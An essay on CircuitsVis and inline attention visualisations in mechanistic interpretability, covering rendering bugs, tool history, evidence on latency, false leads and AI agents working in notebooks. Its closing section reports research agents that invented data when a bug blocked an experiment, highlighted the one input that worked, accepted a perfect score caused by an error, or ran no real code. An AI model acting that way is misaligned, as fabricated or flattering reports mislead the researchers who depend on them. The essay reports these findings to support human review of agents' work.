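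Sometimes the same notebook works in one program and fails in another. The TransformerLens demonstration contains the comment "Plotly needs a different renderer for VSCode/Notebooks vs Colab argh", followed by code that selects one. Three reports about other libraries show what can happen in VS Code:

- In *Lightrun*'s copy of a 2021 bug report, Lightrun's *Plotly 'notebook' renderer creates only blank output using preview notebook editor*, the space under the cell changed size but stayed empty.
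- The forum thread *VS code not showing plotly figures in notebook after closing and reopening* concerns saved charts that appeared in Jupyter but were blank in VS Code until the user reran every cell. Someone who replied couldn't reproduce the fault with a different renderer.
- A user called pnjun found that an editor from the Solara library showed nothing in VS Code but worked as a standalone app in a browser. A developer traced the fault to the way Solara's CDN worked in VS Code, and found that it also affected mathematical formulas and diagrams.

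None of these bugs involves CircuitsVis, but its figures also depend on the notebook program to run a script and let that script download a file. Opening the figure as a standalone page, as pnjun did with the Solara editor, shows whether the notebook program is at fault.

### The state of CircuitsVis in 2026

CircuitsVis changes slowly. In March 2025, TransformerLensOrg's repository had 235 stars, 35 forks and 15 open issues, and nobody had added code since 18 December 2024. The npm package went from version 1.43.2 in February 2025 to 1.43.3 by May 2026. The Python package on PyPI was still at 1.43.2 in February 2026. That version's build record lists Linux 6.2, which came out in 2023, so the package was probably more than two years old by then.

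The npm package had 447 downloads a week in February 2025. This figure is a poor measure of the number of notebook users, because they install the library from PyPI and their browsers load the components from the CDN.

TransformerLens doesn't install CircuitsVis automatically. DepScope's *transformer-lens* lists 22 dependencies for version 3.1.0, from April 2026, and none is CircuitsVis. The main TransformerLens demonstration installs it separately and still used it for attention patterns in January 2026. Larson, who became the primary maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026, published a roadmap that covers model support, loading and tools for contributors but includes no plans for figures. TransformerLens has also switched from Poetry to uv, a faster package manager, while CircuitsVis still uses Poetry.

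This is a modest risk for someone who only needs the existing figures, because the format of an attention pattern hasn't changed and a small library can work for years without updates. Someone who wants to add a new figure has more reason to hesitate, because it might not be released for a long time.

### Figures written by AI models

Custom figures used to be hard to make, mainly because few machine learning researchers knew web programming. AI coding models have largely removed this obstacle. A model can write a class like `TokenColors` from a one-paragraph description, and anywidget suits this workflow because the widget fits in a single cell and needs no build tools. The researcher can try it at once and ask for changes.

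For a larger tool such as HeadVis, Luger and colleagues recommend pointing Claude at the repository to fill in the missing parts. The published file descriptions clearly define the format its code needs to produce. But the page would still load if a program wrote the wrong numbers in the right format, which can happen if it swaps the query and key tokens, for example.

AI models already write much of the code around these figures. One commit in the log of TransformerLens (*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*) added support for at least ten more model types and lists Claude Fable 5 as co-author. Larson is also developing a tool that has Claude draft this kind of code for contributors. The work suits AI well because it can be tested exactly, by checking that the new code produces the same outputs as the original model in Hugging Face's library. For several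 of the additions, the log records a difference of zero.

Another change in the log, co-authored by Claude Sonnet 4.6, shows what can happen when the test is less independent. The code was supposed to load results saved by another program, but it looked for the number of prompts under the name `n_prompts`. Real files store it as `n_done`, so the code would have rejected them. After a reviewer commented, the contributor corrected the name and rewrote a test to use the real file format.

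A figure is open to the same mistake. If a model writes both the component and the sample data, and misunderstands the order of the dimensions, the two will agree and the figure will look right. The researcher should therefore supply at least one input with a known answer. For an attention display, three tokens and a single nonzero weight are enough:

```python
test = torch.zeros(1, 3, 3)
test[0, 2, 0] = 1.0
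```

The figure should show the third token attending to the first, with one bright cell in the lower left corner. If the cell is in the upper right, the code has swapped destinations and sources. This check takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of JavaScript.

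## What inline figures changed in daily research

The usual argument for inline figures is that they let researchers see the relevant numbers sooner after asking a question about a model, so researchers look more often and test more guesses, including some that wouldn't have justified an afternoon of web programming. The time saved is easy to check with an example, but it is harder to show that researchers use it to look more often, or that doing so leads to better conclusions.

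### A working session with and without the widget

Suppose a researcher wants to check whether a head in GPT-2 small connects pronouns to names by looking at its attention weights on the words of a sentence. The model is already in the notebook's memory, whether or not the session uses inline figures.

| Task | Without the tools | With the tools | What saves the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the weights | Write a PyTorch hook that captures them | Look them up in the cache | TransformerLens |
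| Get them to the browser | Save the weights and tokens to a file | Nothing | The widget |
| Draw the sentence | Write a web page in JavaScript | Call one function | The widget |
| Try another sentence | Run the model, save the file, reload the page | Edit the text and rerun the cell | Both |

Suppose saving the file and reloading the page takes two minutes, and rerunning the cell takes ten seconds. Testing twenty sentences would take 40 minutes with reloading and a little over three minutes with the widget. At two minutes each, the researcher would probably try only the most promising sentences and might never reach the one that contradicts their guess.

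Interactive attention displays existed before PySvelte. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) describes one that revealed heads in GPT-2 for list items, verbs and acronyms. PySvelte, two years later, mainly made it easier to build other figures and call them from Python.

### What the makers of the tools report

In *Garcon*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) borrow the phrase "time to first plot" from users of the programming language Julia to describe the wait before a new experiment produces its first figure. They think deep learning researchers often overlook this wait because training a large model takes so long anyway.

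Anthropic's interpretability team saved time by keeping models loaded on a Garcon server, not by using inline figures. The team reports that this drastically reduced waiting but gives no times. By the end of 2021, the team used Garcon for nearly all its interpretability work, and other teams at Anthropic had adopted the tool for occasional exploration.

In their paper on transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues argue that without visualisations, researchers have to rely on summary statistics, which are a very limited way to understand something as complicated as a neural network. They think good interfaces help with both rigour and exploration, if researchers use them to ask the right questions. In the credits, they call interactive visualisations important for exploring large amounts of data. They also say the internal website built on Garcon was important in developing their ideas.

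Nanda had a similar aim for TransformerLens. In the library's main demonstration, he explains that he designed it for exploratory analysis and wanted as little delay as possible between an idea for an experiment and its result. He hoped this would "make it easy for research to feel like play". He wrote the library because he was frustrated with the open-source tools available after he left Anthropic, and he thanks Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah for showing him how good infrastructure speeds up this kind of research.

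All these accounts come from people who built the tools. Olah created PySvelte, Elhage created Garcon, and Nanda wrote TransformerLens and co-wrote CircuitsVis. They were also daily users, so they were well placed to notice a difference, but they had reasons to favor their own work. They don't report how many figures they looked at or how many guesses they tested before and after they had the tools.

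### Evidence from other people

Experiments on data analysis support the idea that waiting discourages exploration. In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer had people explore data with interactive charts and added a 500-millisecond delay to some sessions. With the delay, participants were less active and covered less of the data. In recordings of them thinking aloud, they also made observations, drew generalisations and formed hypotheses at a lower rate. Starting with the delay could hurt a person's performance even in a later session without it.

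*Progressive Analytics* (2016) gives two common rules of thumb for delays. A delay of up to about one second doesn't interrupt a person's flow of thought, and a delay of up to about ten seconds doesn't break their attention to the task. A CircuitsVis figure normally responds to the pointer within one second because the data is already in the page. Rerunning a small model on a short sentence should usually take less than ten seconds, but saving a file and reloading a page by hand probably takes longer.

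These results apply only loosely to transformer research. The effect of a delay varies with the task, and in some visual searches a delay makes no measurable difference. The participants also weren't studying transformers, and in that work thinking of a good test may take much longer than drawing the figure.

There is very little direct evidence about interpretability researchers. In *Visualizing Interpretability*, Davis (2025) surveyed machine learning researchers about their tools, including TransformerLens and CircuitsVis. The published chart of the features they found most valuable shows two responses. Davis also interviewed Shivam Raval, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, about the importance of interactive figures for forming and checking hypotheses. Raval worried that researchers might be reluctant to try new tools.

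CircuitsVis has a clearer place in teaching than in research. TransformerLens' main demonstration uses it to introduce attention patterns, and the arena-in-12-weeks course uses it throughout, so people who learn from either one encounter it early. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* also uses it to show what an attention visualisation looks like. But in all these cases the figure is used for explanation, and a figure can explain a known result well without helping anyone find a new one.

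The clearest example of a discovery made with an inline figure is still in Nanda's *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, where a display of heads in GPT-2 small led him to induction heads he hadn't expected. This is a single case, reported by one of the tool's makers, and nobody knows how long he would have taken to notice those heads with a plain heatmap.

A proper test of inline figures would give two groups of researchers the same model and question, but only one group the widget. The organisers could then count the guesses each group tested and check how many of its conclusions held up on new text. No published study appears to have done this.

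### Other tools that arrived at the same time

Researchers who began using CircuitsVis often started using several other tools at the same time. TransformerLens let them look up nearly any activation by name. Before that, they could use PyTorch's hooks, which Nanda calls "incredibly janky". Those hooks attach to whole layers, so reaching a number inside a layer depends on how the programmer wrote that layer. TransformerLens also loaded more than 40 open models into a common format, which made it easy to repeat an experiment on another model.

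Researchers also displayed many of their results in ordinary charts. In the main demonstration, through the end of the search for induction heads, Nanda uses the attention widget twice and Plotly three times.

TransformerLens' gallery lists eight research projects that involved the library, and Nanda is an author of five. It doesn't record which of them used a widget, and some had little need for one. For example, one project developed ACDC, which searches for circuits automatically. ACDC tries removing each connection in the model and leaves it out if the model's score on the task hardly changes (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*). The algorithm needs access to the activations, but researchers don't have to look at a figure for each connection.

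Seth and colleagues' own library, CircuitKIT, builds on TransformerLens and lets researchers find and evaluate a circuit in four lines of Python. Its methods use the same score format, so researchers can compare the methods without writing conversion code. It also includes inline widgets for exploratory work, though here too the figures are a small part of a mostly numerical workflow.

The cache and hooks probably account for more of the time saved than the widget does. A researcher with TransformerLens but no widget could still draw a heatmap of a head in one line, though it would be harder to read as a sentence. Losing the cache and hooks would mean writing code for each new activation before drawing anything. The credits of the 2021 paper are consistent with this, describing Garcon as "the crucial piece of software infrastructure" behind the analysis.

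### Whether easy figures steer research

A figure that takes one line of code to produce may also influence which questions people ask. Attention weights are especially easy to display because they lie between 0 and 1 and each belongs to a pair of visible words. Elhage and colleagues note that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but these layers are harder to display. A researcher who relies on attention displays could therefore spend years studying the smaller part of the model.

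Elhage and colleagues said they concentrated on attention heads because they had made much more early progress with them, while most neurons were hard to form hypotheses about. Readable figures may have contributed to that progress, and so to the choice. But the neurons would have been difficult anyway if, as later work suggested, many of them respond to several unrelated things.

There is evidence that the usual displays encourage analysts to examine a narrow range of text. *AttentionViz* (2023) reviews earlier attention visualisations and finds that most show a single input. Even with tools for comparing whole models, an analyst has to go through inputs one at a time to find and verify a pattern, so it is tempting to stop after a few sentences that fit it.

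A label given to an attention head can fail on a wider range of text. Earlier researchers had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, based on a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. A short set of similar prompts makes this kind of mistake likely, though the result doesn't show that a widget caused the original label. Luger and colleagues also report that heads rarely behave across a broad dataset as a narrow task suggests.

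Looking more often also produces more false leads. Suppose a head with no interesting role has a 1 per cent chance of showing a convincing pattern on a given sentence by accident. If the heads are independent, the chance that at least one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads does so is

1 − 0.99^144 ≈ 0.76

Over ten sentences, the researcher should expect about 14 such patterns. The 1 per cent rate is invented, and real heads aren't independent, but looking more often still turns up more false leads.

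Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, warn that people may mistake random patterns in a visualisation for insights. Sarma (2024) describes an experiment in which participants were asked to report any reliable observations in an artificial dataset, and more than 60 per cent of their "insights" were false. Trained researchers studying a neural network may do better, but a faster figure won't by itself lower the share of false insights, and may only let them collect true and false ones more quickly.

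*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, by Olah and Jermyn, offers the main defence of looking at data directly. In a mature science, researchers often know the plausible explanations and can choose a measurement that distinguishes between them, but interpretability researchers frequently don't know what the explanations are. Olah and Jermyn compare them to a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy, who could have tested every known hypothesis and still missed nuclear physics. A single number is a poor guide for researchers in that situation because it gives them little help in finding explanations they haven't considered.

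Numbers can mislead as well. Olah and Jermyn cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation that look very different when plotted. They also describe a case from their own research, in which summary statistics for a new way of training sparse autoencoders looked promising. The team realised the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the features.

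Olah created PySvelte and Jermyn co-created HeadVis, so this defence also comes from people who build such tools. They admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work. Their main safeguard is to look for structure too detailed for chance or the measuring method to have produced. They add that the structure might come from the particular input a network is processing instead of the network itself.

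That warning applies to attention grids. If every line of a poem has ten tokens, a head that attends from each line break to the previous one will produce bright cells ten places below the diagonal. A head that looks exactly ten tokens back would have bright cells in the same places. The pattern is real, but much of its regularity comes from the poem. A text with uneven lines would distinguish the two kinds of head.

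Inspecting figures is useful, but that doesn't justify inspecting only short prompts. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* describes visualisation as useful at every stage from the first hypothesis to the final checks, but says that any claim needs support from further experiments. A researcher can form a guess from a few sentences and set aside others to test it. It also helps to record how many heads and sentences the researcher searched, because one striking head found among 144 is weaker evidence than one chosen in advance.

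### AI agents in notebooks

Some researchers now delegate much of this work to AI agents, which are language models that plan and run code with little supervision. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes the interpretability company's experiments with such agents over several months. The biggest lesson was to give agents direct access to a live notebook.

Notebooks help AI agents for much the same reasons they help human researchers. An agent that writes scripts has to reload the model on every run, so a trivial error after several minutes of loading means starting over. In a notebook, the agent can correct one cell and continue. Agents using scripts also tended to leave behind many near-identical files and scattered images, whereas a notebook keeps the code, results and comments together. These advantages come from the notebook and its kernel, and would remain without interactive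 figures.

Goodfire's system returns text, error messages and images to the agent. A plain chart can reach the agent as an image, but a CircuitsVis figure is HTML that needs a browser to become a picture. The HTML does contain the data, but even a short sentence would give the agent about 170,000 characters to read. The agent can get a more useful answer by printing the three largest weights in one row:

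```python
weights, sources = pattern[5, 11].topk(3)
for w, s in zip(weights.tolist(), sources.tolist()):
    print(s, repr(labels[s]), round(w, 3))
```

This shows where head 5 attends from position 11. An agent that can control a browser could screenshot the widget and move the pointer, but it would have to infer numbers from colours when the exact values are already in memory.

Haklay and colleagues built an agent that works in this direct way. The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, could call functions for attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching, all based on TransformerLens. For each head or MLP layer, it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments, read the results and revised its hypotheses. It made 6,382 function calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

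The attention function leaves out the start marker and rescales the other weights to sum to 1. This removes the bright left column, but it can make an inactive head look active. If the weights are 0.90 on the marker, 0.06 on "John" and 0.04 on "gave", the agent sees 0.60 for "John" and 0.40 for "gave". A person looking at the full grid would notice that the head was mostly inactive, but an agent needs the original weight on the marker to see this.

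Haklay and colleagues also compared the agent with a simpler system that gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass. On six tasks from earlier research, the agent did about as well, with no consistent gain from choosing its own experiments. However, systems scored well by matching published explanations. The model might have remembered some of these or guessed them from the prompts, which would hide any benefit from better experiments. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that quick access to more results is enough by itself to produce better explanations.

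Other projects produce both data for agents and figures for people. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) provides an interactive web page where readers can hide weak connections in a circuit and click on the rest for details. Claude, which helped summarise the same circuits, received the graph and its labels as data. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) saves its results as tables and structured text, along with PDF figures.

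People still need to see what the agents have done. Seer runs agents in notebooks on remote machines and lets the researcher watch them work. Goodfire found that human checking had become the main bottleneck, and that its agents were too optimistic about their results. Some invented data when a bug blocked the real experiment, emphasised the one input in a hundred that worked, or accepted a perfect score that came from an error. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an agent that didn't understand what validation meant and ran no real code. Goodfire's examples involve models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the company expected many of these faults to fade as models improved.

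Inline figures may become more useful for reviewing research than for doing it. If an agent reports that an attention head connects pronouns to names, a saved image shows only the sentence and head that the agent selected. An attention widget that shows every head in the layer lets the reviewer check whether other heads do the same. The reviewer can also take a few seconds to run their own sentence in the next cell instead of relying on the agent's examples.
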